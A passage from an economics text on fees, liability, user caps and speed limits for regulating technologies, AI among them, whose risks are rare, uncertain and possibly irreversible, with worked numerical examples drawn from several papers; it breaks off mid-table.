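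A firm that can safely wait should not pay the extra 8, because it already gives up the option to wait when it deploys. Suppose first-period earnings were 15 instead of 10. Early deployment would then be worth 11 to society, more than the 8 from waiting. A firm exposed to rivals would keep 3 after paying a fee of 20, so it would rightly deploy. A firm with a secure position would also keep 3 if it deployed, but it could get 8 by waiting, so it would wait even though deploying is better for society.

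Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats the extra charge as a "shadow tax" on development that leads a decision-maker who ignores learning to make the right choice. In the all-or-nothing example, this tax equals the quasi-option value. When a planner can develop part of the land, the two differ because the tax must be set for one additional hectare. The tax then equals the expected later loss from developing that hectare, counting only the cases in which the planner would want it undeveloped.

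An official could also set the wrong fee by using option value, a measure from the study of business investment. Fisher argued that it was formally equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two measure different things. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the firm waits, which is 8 here. The business measure is how much better off the firm is because it can wait, which is 8 − 6 = 2. If the official added only 2 to the fee, a firm with rivals would still make a profit of 4 from deploying early.

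Officials also need to know what each firm knows. Fujii and Ishikawa (2012), in *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions*, study two players who make irreversible investments. When the players have different information, their separate decisions don't produce the best outcome, and a regulator may be unable to use the option to delay. A government could avoid the race by reserving the market for one firm while the tests continue, but this would create a monopoly and, like any national fee, would not bind a rival abroad.

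### A fee that changes with the evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) let the evidence build up over decades rather than two periods. Their model economy has many sectors, each with one firm that chooses between an old, safe technology and a new one that improves faster. They have AI in mind as the new technology, which may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call that discovery a disaster, and it comes at an unpredictable time, if at all.

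After a disaster, every sector that still uses the new technology does damage each year. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when somebody misuses it. Firms want to switch back to the old technology, but some cannot. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

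Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The yearly fall in that belief is

arrival rate × belief × (1 − belief).

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial belief that a disaster is coming at 20 per cent. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. They set the arrival rate at 5 per cent a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. If no disaster occurs, the belief falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year and reaches 8.4 per cent after 20 years and 3.3 per cent after 40.

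Firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The fee that corrects this is a yearly charge for using the technology before any disaster:

fee = probability of disaster × arrival rate × chance of irreversibility × (social damage − private damage) × technology quality ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

Social damage is the total damage, and private damage is the part the firm bears. The last step, dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate, converts yearly damage that grows forever into a present value.

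In the most dangerous sector, social damage is five times the sector's output every year. The chance that the disaster arrives this year is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 per cent. Half of the sectors cannot switch back, so the chance of being trapped this year is 0.5 per cent. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2.6 per cent, the permanent damage is equivalent to 5 ÷ 0.014 = 357 years of the sector's output. When Acemoglu and Lensman compare firms' choices with the best ones, they set annual private damage at the square root of annual social damage, so the firm bears the equivalent of √5 ÷ 0.014 = 160 years of output and other people bear the remaining 197. The fee is 0.5 per cent of those 197 years, or about 99 per cent of a year's output.

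The same calculation gives these starting fees:

| Growth of the new technology | Social damage twice output | Social damage five times output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 per cent a year | 21 per cent of output | 99 per cent of output |
| 3.8 per cent a year | 146 per cent of output | 6.9 times output |

The fee is the expected harm to others from one more year of use. It doesn't need a surcharge for a lost option, because each sector has only one firm, which keeps its market while it waits. The fee is proportional to the chance of irreversibility, so a firm should pay half as much if it can prove it has halved that chance, perhaps by keeping the old system in working order.

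The jump from 99 per cent to 6.9 times output comes entirely from a 1.2-percentage-point rise in expected growth, which narrows the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate from 1.4 points to 0.2. Nobody can forecast the growth of a new technology over many decades to within a point. The formula is therefore a better guide to which firms should pay more, and when, than to the exact amount.

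### How slowly adoption should go

Under these assumptions, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If firms paid no fee, the same formulas would give about 30 and 40 years respectively.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its capacity for damage grows faster, so being trapped with it does more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them.

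In the calibrated example, faster growth should delay adoption in the most dangerous sectors but speed it up in the safest ones, because they gain more by switching and risk less damage. The safest sectors should start after about 9 years at the higher growth rate and after about 18 at the lower one. Whenever the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth should speed up adoption.

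The fee should change as the years pass without a disaster. Its yearly percentage change is

growth rate − arrival rate × (1 − belief).

At 2.6 per cent growth, the fee falls from the start, by 5 × 0.8 − 2.6 = 1.4 per cent a year, and later by nearly 2.4 per cent a year. But if a disaster, when one is coming, took 50 years on average to arrive, the arrival rate would be only 2 per cent. Each quiet year would then be weaker evidence of safety, while the potential damage would still grow by 2.6 per cent, so the fee would keep rising for as long as nothing happened. The fee eventually falls to zero only if the arrival rate is higher than the growth rate.

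These changes are in dollars. As a share of the sector's output, the fee always falls as long as no disaster occurs, so a firm might pay more dollars each year and still find the fee easier to afford. For the most dangerous sector, the share falls from 99 per cent to 42 per cent after 20 years and 16 per cent after 40.

### Why one rate cannot change the order

To set a separate fee for each sector, a government needs detailed knowledge of the damage in each one, so it may prefer to charge every sector the same fee. A uniform fee delays adoption in every sector but cannot change which one adopts first.

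Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of the technology in social media would do damage worth five times the sector's output, of which the companies would bear one-fifth. In a second sector, say accountancy, the damage would be twice output, and the firms would bear all of it. With the other figures as before and growth at 2.6 per cent, one year's use carries these expected costs as a percentage of output:

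| Sector | Cost to the firm | Cost to society | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 36 | 179 | 143 |
| Accountancy | 71 | 71 | 0 |

If both sectors gain equally from the technology, accountancy should adopt it first. But social media companies face the lower private cost, so without a fee they adopt it first. A uniform fee doesn't change this order at any rate, because it raises both costs by the same amount. A fee of 50 per cent of output would raise the private cost to 86 per cent for social media and 121 per cent for accountancy, and a fee of 100 per cent would raise them to 136 and 171 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman use a similar case, pointing out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platforms that carry it.

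A uniform fee can work if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. The government should then set the fee for the sector that is next in line to adopt. Safer sectors already using the technology would pay more than the harm they do to others, but they would still find it worth using. A uniform levy on computing power would depend on the same condition, because it doesn't vary with what the computing is for.

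If the condition fails, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting safer sectors choose freely while barring the most dangerous ones until a set date. As long as firms bear less than the full damage, some rule of this kind is better than doing nothing, and adding a fee is better still. The official needs to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but needs less information than setting a separate fee for each sector would require.

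### When partial commitments change the answer

The two-period example offered an all-or-nothing choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that for such choices the prospect of better information can only count against an irreversible commitment, because the information is useful only to someone who has kept the choice open. But firms usually decide how much of something to do, and the result may not hold for those decisions.

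In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highways. If the planner will soon learn more about the future value of farms and roads, the best plan is to pave less now. Information has this effect only if some possible findings would lead the planner to pave more and others would make the planner regret having paved so much.

In another example, a person divides a fixed sum of money between spending now and saving for later. Spending is irreversible, and the person will soon learn more about the return on savings. That information will let the person invest more wisely, which is a reason to spend less now. It will also make the person better off in future, which is a reason to spend more now. The second effect is stronger when risk aversion is above 1. The earlier calculations about growth and extinction used values of 2 and 3, and at those values the prospect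 of learning leads to less caution.

A society that is gradually using up a lake's capacity to absorb waste is in a somewhat similar position, so an official cannot assume that a better study due next year justifies a higher fee this year. But Epstein's savings example has no threshold at which a little more spending is disastrous, so it is weak evidence against caution where such a threshold may exist. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) also defend the original result against Epstein in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finding that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise. They agree that it fails when people are unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, as in the savings example when risk aversion is high.

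### When people learn by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that evidence arrives at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms can be discovered only through use. He calls learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing.

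The distinction can reverse the answer in the two-period example. If nobody can discover whether the technology is harmful without deploying it, a firm that waits still won't know in the second period. Waiting is then worth zero, and deploying now is worth 6.

Gans's own model also has two periods, and the government chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share that has adopted. The table shows the best first-period share in his model, using illustrative figures. Full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 40 per period. There is no discounting, and the laboratory tests are perfect.

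| Source of evidence | 20 per cent chance of harm, reversible | 20 per cent, irreversible | 28 per cent, reversible | 28 per cent, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | All | All | None | None |
| Laboratory tests | All | None | None | None |
| Use | All | Two-thirds | All | 43 per cent |

With a 28 per cent chance of harm, the first period of full adoption loses 1.2 on average, because the expected damage of 11.2 exceeds the benefit of 10. If adoption is reversible, the loss is worth accepting. The government finds out whether AI is harmful, and there is a 72 per cent chance that everyone can safely get the benefit of 10 in the second period. That adds 7.2 on average, for a total expected gain of 6.

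Irreversibility makes the government more careful, but it may still want some adoption. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, it would let two-thirds of the economy adopt, compared with all of it without learning. If the chance is 28 per cent, it would let 43 per cent of the economy adopt, compared with none without learning.

Learning by doing can also make the correct fee lower than the expected harm. Suppose a firm tries the technology in the reversible case with a 28 per cent chance of harm, and its competitors copy it once it proves safe, leaving the pioneer no later profit. If the government charges the full expected damage of 11.2, the pioneer loses 1.2 and will not try. But its trial gives others information worth 7.2. Subtracting that value from the expected damage gives a fee of 4, which leaves the pioneer with 6, the same as society's gain. In this case, adding a surcharge for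 a lost option would move the fee further from the correct level.

Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weak cybersecurity, because a society can suffer a fair amount of these and still change course. The argument fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it, as does setting a fee by trial and error. We can learn about the risk of such a catastrophe from early use only if milder warnings come first. Staged release to small groups of users is based on the hope that they will.

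Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that early adoption might teach people about misuse, but they leave that case to future work. They defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but can miss what happens when many people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have broader effects after release.

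Whether the fee should go up or down therefore depends mainly on whether evidence can be gathered without deployment, and irreversibility makes a mistake about this worse. Testers can check before release whether an AI system would usefully help someone make a pathogen, so a firm that releases the system untested should pay for the lost option as well as the expected harm. But laboratory tests can't show what ten years of AI tutoring would do to a generation of schoolchildren. A few schools have to try it, and they should probably pay a reduced fee as long as they can still go back to ordinary teaching.

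## When a limit works better than a fee

A fee leaves the decision to whoever pays it. If a government charges schools for trying an AI tutor, the number of schools that try it depends on what they think it is worth. The government could instead choose the number itself by setting a limit, a rule that caps or forbids an activity. Economists call this quantity regulation. With perfect information, the choice between a fee and a limit would not matter. In the factory example, a fee of 30 dollars and a cap of 50 units both lead to an output of 50. The two rules have different effects when officials are wrong about something, and which rule is better depends on what they are wrong about.

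### Weitzman's rule

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard comparison of fees and limits. He assumed that firms know more about their own costs than officials do.

Suppose officials want a factory to remove some of its smoke. They expect removing the r-th ton to cost the factory 20 + r dollars and to spare the neighbours 60 − 3r dollars of damage. Both amounts are 30 dollars at the tenth ton, so officials can either order the factory to remove ten tons or charge it 30 dollars for every ton it emits.

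If each ton costs 2 dollars more to remove than expected, the best amount to remove falls to 9.5 tons, where 22 + r = 60 − 3r. Under the limit the factory still removes ten tons, which wastes ½ × 0.5 × 2 = 0.50 dollars. Under the fee it stops at eight tons, where the cost of removing another ton reaches 30 dollars. That ton would spare the neighbours 36 dollars of damage, so the fee wastes ½ × 1.5 × 6 = 4.50 dollars. If removal is instead 2 dollars cheaper than expected, the factory removes too little under the limit and too much under the fee, but the amounts wasted are the same, so the limit is better by 4 dollars in both cases.

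The fee works better when the cost of removing each extra ton rises steeply and the damage it prevents falls slowly. Suppose the r-th ton costs 3r dollars to remove and prevents 40 − r dollars of damage. At expected costs, it is still best to remove ten tons, which a 30-dollar fee would achieve. If each ton costs 2 dollars more than expected, the best amount is still 9.5 tons, and the limit still wastes 0.50 dollars. The fee now leads the factory to remove 9⅓ tons, which wastes only about 0.06 dollars, or about 0.44 less than the limit.

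The general rule needs three quantities. The cost slope c is how much more each successive ton costs to remove, the damage slope b is how much less damage each successive ton prevents, and u is the surprise in costs. After the surprise, the best amount changes by u ÷ (b + c). The factory changes its removal by u ÷ c under the fee and by nothing under the limit. Each ton of error widens the gap between cost and benefit by b + c dollars, so the waste is the area of a triangle, ½ × (b + c) × error². This gives

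waste under the limit = u² ÷ 2(b + c)

waste under the fee = u²b² ÷ 2c²(b + c).

Subtracting the second from the first, and writing s² for the average value of u², gives

fee's advantage over the limit = s² × (c − b) ÷ 2c².

In the examples, where s² is 4, the fee's advantage is −4 when c = 1 and b = 3, and 0.44 when c = 3 and b = 1. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that when marginal costs are fairly flat, a small error in the price produces a large error in the quantity. That error does the most harm when the damage slope is steep.

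### Uncertain damage and dangerous thresholds

The formula does not include uncertainty about the damage. Suppose costs are as expected in the first example, but each ton removed spares the neighbours 2 dollars more than officials thought. The factory does not respond to the damage itself, so under either rule it removes ten tons when it should remove 10.5, and the waste is 0.50 dollars. The very wide range of estimates for laboratory pandemics is therefore no reason in itself to prefer limits, because an official with a bad estimate would set both the cap and the fee wrong.

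An exception arises when surprises in cost and damage tend to go in the same direction. In the second example, where the fee was better, suppose that whenever removal costs 2 dollars per ton more than expected, it also prevents 2 dollars per ton more damage. Removing ten tons is then always best, since 3r + 2 = 42 − r. The limit wastes nothing, but the fee still leads the factory to remove 9⅓ tons, which wastes 0.89 dollars. In general, the fee's advantage falls by the covariance of the two surprises (the average of their product) divided by c. Here that is 4 ÷ 3, which turns an advantage of 0.44 dollars into a disadvantage of 0.89 dollars.

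This could easily happen with a new technology. If a system is more capable than anyone expected, it is probably both more profitable and more dangerous. With a fee fixed in advance, the higher profit would lead firms to use the system heavily when they should be limiting its use. If the system is instead more profitable but less dangerous than expected, or the reverse, the case for a fee is stronger.

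The usual argument for limits concerns thresholds. Suppose the smoke's only damage is that it will kill an orchard worth 600 dollars unless the factory removes at least ten tons. With the costs of the first example, a limit that requires removing ten tons always saves the orchard. Under a fee of 30 dollars a ton, the orchard dies half the time, because the factory removes only eight tons when costs are high. A fee of 32 dollars would always save the orchard, but when costs are low the factory would remove 14 tons. Removing the extra four tons would cost 120 dollars and benefit nobody.

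That argument requires officials to know where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 20 tons, each ton removed cuts the chance of losing the orchard by 5 percentage points, which is worth 30 dollars. Because that value is the same for every ton, the damage slope is zero and the formula favours the fee by 2 dollars. The chemical depot is a similar case, because every extra tank adds the same amount to the risk. When nobody knows where the threshold is, Weitzman's rule gives little support to the common view that a catastrophic threshold calls for a hard limit.

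Officials can also combine a limit with a fee. In the first example, they could order the factory to remove ten tons, sell it exemptions at 31.50 dollars a ton, and pay it 28.50 dollars for every ton it removes beyond ten. The factory would then remove 9.5 tons when costs are high and 10.5 when they are low, the right amount in each case. The two prices work because they match the damage at those two levels of removal. If more cost levels were possible, officials would need more prices. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, credit Weitzman with the observation that rules can lie anywhere between a pure fee and a pure limit.

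Selling exemptions from a cap is a mistake when officials know of a deadly threshold. At 31.50 dollars a ton, the factory would buy exemptions for half a ton and kill the orchard. In such cases, it makes more sense to keep the cap absolute and charge a fee for any harm the activity does below it.

### A developer who is too optimistic

In Weitzman's comparison, the firm knows more about its costs than officials do. Guerreiro and colleagues, in a model first circulated in 2023, study a case where officials cannot see what the firm believes about the harm. They conclude that a limit then works better than an ordinary fee.

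The model has one developer and two periods. Each user of the developer's algorithm gets some benefit and does an unknown amount of harm to everyone else. In the first period, the developer can sell to the whole population or only to some of it. Selling to more people makes it more likely that the developer will discover how harmful the algorithm is before the second period, when it can still withdraw the algorithm. As the only seller, the developer charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, but it bears at most the harm that falls on a single household.

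A simplified example with illustrative figures shows how the rules compare. Suppose the algorithm could give a million people 10 dollars of benefit each per period, over two periods that count equally. Officials see a 50 per cent chance that it causes 40 dollars of harm per user per period, and a 50 per cent chance that it is harmless. A test on 500,000 people would certainly show which is true. For a smaller test, the chance of finding out is the square root of its share of 500,000, so a test on 125,000 people has a 50 per cent chance.

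Each person in the test costs society 20 − 10 = 10 dollars on average. An answer is worth 5 million dollars, because half the time it lets a million people safely get 10 dollars each in the second period. The best test has 125,000 users and costs 1.25 million dollars. It has a 50 per cent chance of producing an answer, which is worth 2.5 million on average, so the net gain is 1.25 million. A test on 500,000 people would cost 5 million, as much as an answer is worth. An unregulated developer that bears none of the harm would sell to everybody at once.

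Liability works if the developer agrees with the officials about the risk. The developer receives the whole benefit through the price and pays for the whole harm in court, so its expected profit equals society's expected gain, and it chooses the test that is best for society. But a developer that puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent expects to pay only 12 dollars per user. It expects to lose 2 dollars on each test user, so it tests on 500,000 people. A developer that puts the chance at 20 per cent expects to pay 8 dollars per user, which is less than the price, so it releases the algorithm to everyone.

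An ex ante fee of 20 dollars per user, based on the officials' own estimate, partly solves this. It makes the developer pay the right price for the test, but doesn't change what the developer hopes to gain from the answer. The developer that sees a 30 per cent chance of harm expects a 70 per cent chance of selling a safe product in the second period. It therefore values an answer at 7 million dollars instead of 5 million, and tests on 245,000 people.

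Guerreiro and colleagues derive the fee that would correct this as well:

fee = expected harm to others + harm the developer underestimates to itself + chance of an answer × (developer's value of the answer − society's value of it).

For a test on 125,000 people, the first term is 2.5 million dollars. The middle term is zero here because the developer suffers none of the harm. The last term is ½ × (7 − 5) = 1 million dollars, so the total fee is 3.5 million dollars. If the same formula sets the fee at every other size, the developer faces the same choice as society and picks the best test.

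To calculate the last term, officials have to know what the developer believes. If they ask, the developer can save 1 million dollars by pretending to be as worried as the officials are. It would then pay the ordinary fee of 20 dollars per user and could run its larger test. Optimistic developers owe the most under this formula, so they have the most to gain by hiding their optimism.

Officials who cannot observe developers' beliefs can still charge every developer the same rate per user. This works well enough in the second period because the evidence is public, so officials can charge nothing if the algorithm is worth releasing and the whole price if it is not. In the first period, the best single rate is too low for some developers and too high for others. The table shows the size of the test and, in brackets, society's expected gain in millions of dollars.

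| Rule | Developer sees 50 per cent chance of harm | 30 per cent | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 125,000 (1.25) | 500,000 (0) | 1,000,000 (−5) |
| Fee of 20 dollars per user | 125,000 (1.25) | 245,000 (1.05) | 320,000 (0.80) |
| Fee of 24 dollars per user | 64,000 (1.15) | 125,000 (1.25) | 163,000 (1.22) |
| Limit of 125,000 users | 125,000 (1.25) | 125,000 (1.25) | 125,000 (1.25) |

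The last row is the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is small, and otherwise caps the number of users at the best size for a test. In the second stage, it uses the results to either approve the algorithm for everybody or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model tests on exactly the number allowed. Even the most pessimistic one would like to test on more people than the regulator would, since the developer collects the revenue and bears little of the harm.

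The limit is slightly better than every fee in the table. With these figures, a fee of 24 dollars loses at most about 8 per cent of the possible gain, whereas liability can turn the gain into a large loss.

An appendix shows that an unusual fee could achieve the same result as the limit. The government would charge nothing if the developer sold to exactly the right number of users. At any other number, it would take all the revenue from the test plus what the developer hoped to earn later from the information. This is a limit with a fine for breaking it, which few people would call a Pigouvian fee, and officials have to know the best size of the test before they can set it. The result of Guerreiro and colleagues therefore counts against charging a constant amount per user but doesn't rule out more elaborate fee schedules.

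The constant fee works even less well when the developer has limited assets. In the example, the fee is 20 dollars per user and the price is only 10. If the developer can pay no more than it earns from sales, an extra test user costs it nothing, so it will test on at least 500,000 people whatever it believes. The cap on users still works, because the developer doesn't need money to obey it.

Governments already use rules of this kind. In 2015 the British financial regulator introduced a "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms try out products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since copied it, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a release to learn about the risks to society. In April 2026 the AI company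 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues interpret as an example of a firm doing this.

### What the result assumes

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs and treat the developer's optimism as a fixed difference of opinion that contains no information about the true risk. If the developer's estimate of 20 per cent is right, the order of the rules in the table reverses. Liability leads the developer to release the product to everyone immediately, which then brings society 10 million dollars over the two periods. The fee of 20 dollars per user yields about 7 million dollars and the limit only 4.25 million, partly because the regulator withdraws a product that is probably safe whenever the test gives no answer.

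Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges for actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment. These conditions often hold for ordinary product faults. For a catastrophe, there is some reason to side with the regulator, because the developers who go ahead first are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger.

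The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out a main advantage of a uniform fee, which is that the firms that can cut back most cheaply cut back the most. With several developers, the regulator would have to divide the permitted users among them, and would need to know whose algorithm is the most dangerous or whose test would reveal the most. One company's results might also tell the others what they need to know, so if ten companies each ran a test of the best size for a single company, one of those tests might be enough.

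A more serious assumption for catastrophic risk is that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on an eighth of the population does an eighth of the harm. If a single user could cause the whole disaster, perhaps by getting help to make a pathogen, a small test would be about as dangerous as a full release. Any test in the example would then carry an expected harm of $20 million. Society could gain only $15 million from selling to everyone and learning the answer combined, so the regulator should forbid the test.

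Small tests can also miss rare harms. If 125,000 people use an algorithm without a disaster, the 3/n bound rules out a risk of more than about 1 in 40,000 per user. A much smaller risk could still be intolerable with 8 billion users. In the model, the first few users always provide a lot of information for their number, so limited testing looks better than it does in this example.

Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight when a release is irreversible. The policy is then to permit the release if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and to ban it otherwise. This rule ignores the value of waiting to learn more, known as quasi-option value.

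### When an ordinary fee is enough

Gans, who contrasted laboratory tests with learning by doing, supports the fee with a different model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). In this model, either of two competing technologies may turn out to be harmful. Scientists decide which one to improve, and firms in many industries decide which one to use. He shows that if the government charges the provider of each technology for the harm expected from the evidence so far, firms use the right technology and scientists divide their efforts correctly between the two.

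In the model, the fee does not reduce the provider's reward for improving the technology, because it also applies to the previous version, which buyers could otherwise use for free. Suppose that each improvement adds 10 dollars of value, so the old version is worth 10 dollars and the new one 20, and that the fee is 6 dollars. A buyer would gain 10 − 6 = 4 dollars from using the old version, so the provider can charge 16 for the new one. After paying the fee, the provider keeps 10 dollars, the same as it would without a fee.

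Gans also identifies a drawback of bans. Suppose a technology is worth 10 dollars to a user and does 15 dollars of harm. A ban on its use and a fee of 15 dollars would both stop people using it. But if one more improvement would raise its value to 20 dollars, it would be worth using despite the harm. Scientists have a reason to make that improvement under the fee but not under the ban. Banning research is even worse in his model, because people keep using the harmful version they already have. The argument depends on the harm staying at 15 dollars as the technology improves. If the harm doubled along with the value, the improved version would do 30 dollars of harm for 20 dollars of benefit, so the ban would not block a worthwhile improvement.

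Gans assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues give this as the reason the two papers disagree. His fee also has to differ by industry, and the government has to charge it before anyone has shown that the technology is harmful. He doubts this would be practical or politically easy. When he allows charges only after evidence of harm and assumes that firms cannot always pay in full, the fee no longer always leads to the best outcome. He still finds that liability does better than bans in many cases.

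### A cap that works whatever the firm learns

The regulator in these models knows how evidence arrives, even if it cannot predict what the evidence will show. Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, drop this assumption. In their model, a firm develops a technology in steps it cannot undo, and privately learns along the way whether the technology is safe. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how quickly, so it considers the worst result each rule could produce, over every possible way the firm might learn, and chooses the rule whose worst result is least bad.

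A flat entry fee combined with a hard cap provably achieves this. The firm pays once to take part, then pays nothing for each step up to the cap.

A charge per step fails because of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the firm is just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Suppose each step earns the firm 10 million dollars if the technology is safe and costs it 10 million if the technology is harmful. Everyone else together gains or loses the same amount, but if the technology is harmful, they also lose a further amount, in millions of dollars, equal to the square of the total number of steps. A firm that is 51 per cent sure the technology is safe expects to earn 0.2 million dollars per step, so it never stops. After 100 steps, everyone else has an expected loss of 4.88 billion dollars.

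A fee of 2 million dollars per step stops that firm, but not one that is 61 per cent sure. After 100 steps, the expected loss to everyone else would still be 3.48 billion dollars, after subtracting 200 million in fee revenue. A linear fee only raises how confident a firm must be before it takes harmful risks. Such a fee works worst when no bad news arrives for a long time and each uneventful step makes the firm just confident enough to take the next one. Technologies that fail rarely but disastrously produce this kind of evidence. A fee that rises steeply enough with each step would also protect the public, and a hard cap is the extreme version of such a fee.

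The proof starts with the case where the firm learns nothing. No rule can guarantee the regulator more than it could get in that case. The entry fee and cap provide exactly that much when the firm learns nothing, so the proof only has to show that learning never makes the regulator worse off. If the firm stops before the cap, it must have received bad news, because there is no fee per step to make it stop. The regulator is by assumption more cautious than the firm, so it also prefers to stop. If the firm continues to the cap, it may have had good news or weak news. But the regulator's initial expectations already averaged over everything the firm might discover, so stopping at the cap is worth as much on average as it was before anyone learned anything.

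Suppose everyone in the example begins 80 per cent sure the technology is safe. The firm then expects to earn 6 million dollars per step. The best rule sets the cap at 30 steps and the entry fee at 180 million dollars, all that the firm expects to earn. At that cap, the public's expected gain from the technology is zero, so the guarantee consists entirely of revenue. A regulator that cared little about revenue would set the cap close to 15 steps, where the public's expected gain from the technology is highest. For a disaster that money cannot repair, the lower cap is surely better.

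The cap gives a guarantee against the worst case, but it still stops a firm that discovers after 30 steps that the technology is completely safe. The regulator can raise or lower the cap as its own evidence improves, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that such an adaptive cap again has the best worst-case guarantee. But the cap should respond only to what the regulator itself learns, so a regulator without technical expertise would have to leave it unchanged. The results also assume that payments cannot depend on the harm that actually occurs, so they do not cover liability.

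### A cap on speed

A fixed cap limits how far a technology may be scaled up but not how fast. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that cannot be scaled back down, where people learn both by scaling up and by waiting at the present scale. They recommend a cap that rises over time as evidence comes in. To set it, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology and had only its own evidence, then forbids the firm to go any faster.

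Here too the proof begins with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. In that case, no rule can do better than letting the regulator choose the path. A cap achieves this because the firm is keener to expand than the regulator and so expands right up to the cap. A better-informed firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows, to keep the scale low in case bad news arrives. The regulator values that precaution even more than the firm does.

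For example, suppose that holding back this year costs a firm 2 million dollars in earnings. There is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case holding back prevents 200 million dollars of damage, of which the firm would bear 40 million. The firm holds back because its expected saving is 4 million dollars, and the expected saving to society is 20 million. Whenever holding back leaves the firm better off, society benefits too, so private knowledge that slows the firm down never makes the cap work worse.

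The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will still want to keep later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Any other rule with the same guarantee must include the same cap and let the firm reach it without penalty, so it can differ only in its payments below the cap, such as a reward for expanding. Once the firm is under way, the regulator would want to remove such a reward, because without it the firm might stop early, which would be good for the public. A firm that foresaw this would not believe the promise of a reward. This matters for rare harms because a regulator may have to keep to its rule through decades in which nothing happens.

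This version has no entry fee because the regulator gives no weight to revenue. The result also holds if waiting makes the technology safer, for example by giving researchers time to develop a vaccine or governments time to pass laws. The regulator would include that benefit when choosing its own preferred path and set a slower limit.

Both caps apply to a single number that stands for the level of the technology. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that this number could be the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The guarantees then hold only if danger increases with that number and a firm cannot make a model more dangerous without changing it.

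## Taxing a measurable stand-in for the harm

Governments can also tax a measurable stand-in for the harm, which economists call a proxy. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* that most corrective policies work this way. For example, the damage from second-hand smoke depends on who is nearby, but every packet of cigarettes carries the same tax. Most road tolls vary little during the day, although traffic jams occur at particular hours.

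Rare harms need stand-ins even more because officials can measure the number of tanks, voyages or experiments, or the computing power used for AI, but can't directly measure how much each one raises the probability of harm.

### The best single rate

A single rate is too high for safer payers and too low for more dangerous ones, as with the two shipping firms earlier. Diamond (1973) studied prices for congested facilities in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* and found that the best single rate is the average harm per unit, weighted by how strongly each payer responds to the price.

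To see why, suppose the government raises the fee by one dollar and each firm makes a few units fewer. Each missing unit spares other people the harm that firm's units do, but it also loses a benefit that was worth about as much as the fee. The rate is right when the harm avoided equals the benefit lost. For two firms, that gives

fee = (response₁ × harm₁ + response₂ × harm₂) ÷ (response₁ + response₂),

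where the response is the number of units a firm cuts for each extra dollar.

Suppose a cleaner firm does 10 dollars of harm per unit and a dirtier one does 90, and each cuts one unit for every dollar of the fee. Without a fee, the waste is ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 dollars at the cleaner firm and ½ × 90 × 90 = 4,050 at the dirtier one, or 4,100 in total. The best single fee is 50 dollars per unit. The cleaner firm then cuts 40 units too many and the dirtier one 40 too few, which wastes ½ × 40 × 40 = 800 dollars at each. The fee therefore saves 2,500 of the 4,100 dollars, or 61 per cent of what separate fees matched to each firm's harm would save.

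If the cleaner firm responds to the fee four times as strongly as the dirtier one, the best rate falls to (4 × 10 + 90) ÷ 5 = 26 dollars, because a higher fee would mostly stop production that does little harm. The table compares the best rate with the simple average of 50 dollars.

| Who responds more strongly | Share of the gain at 50 dollars | Best single rate | Share of the gain at the best rate |
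|---|---|---|---|
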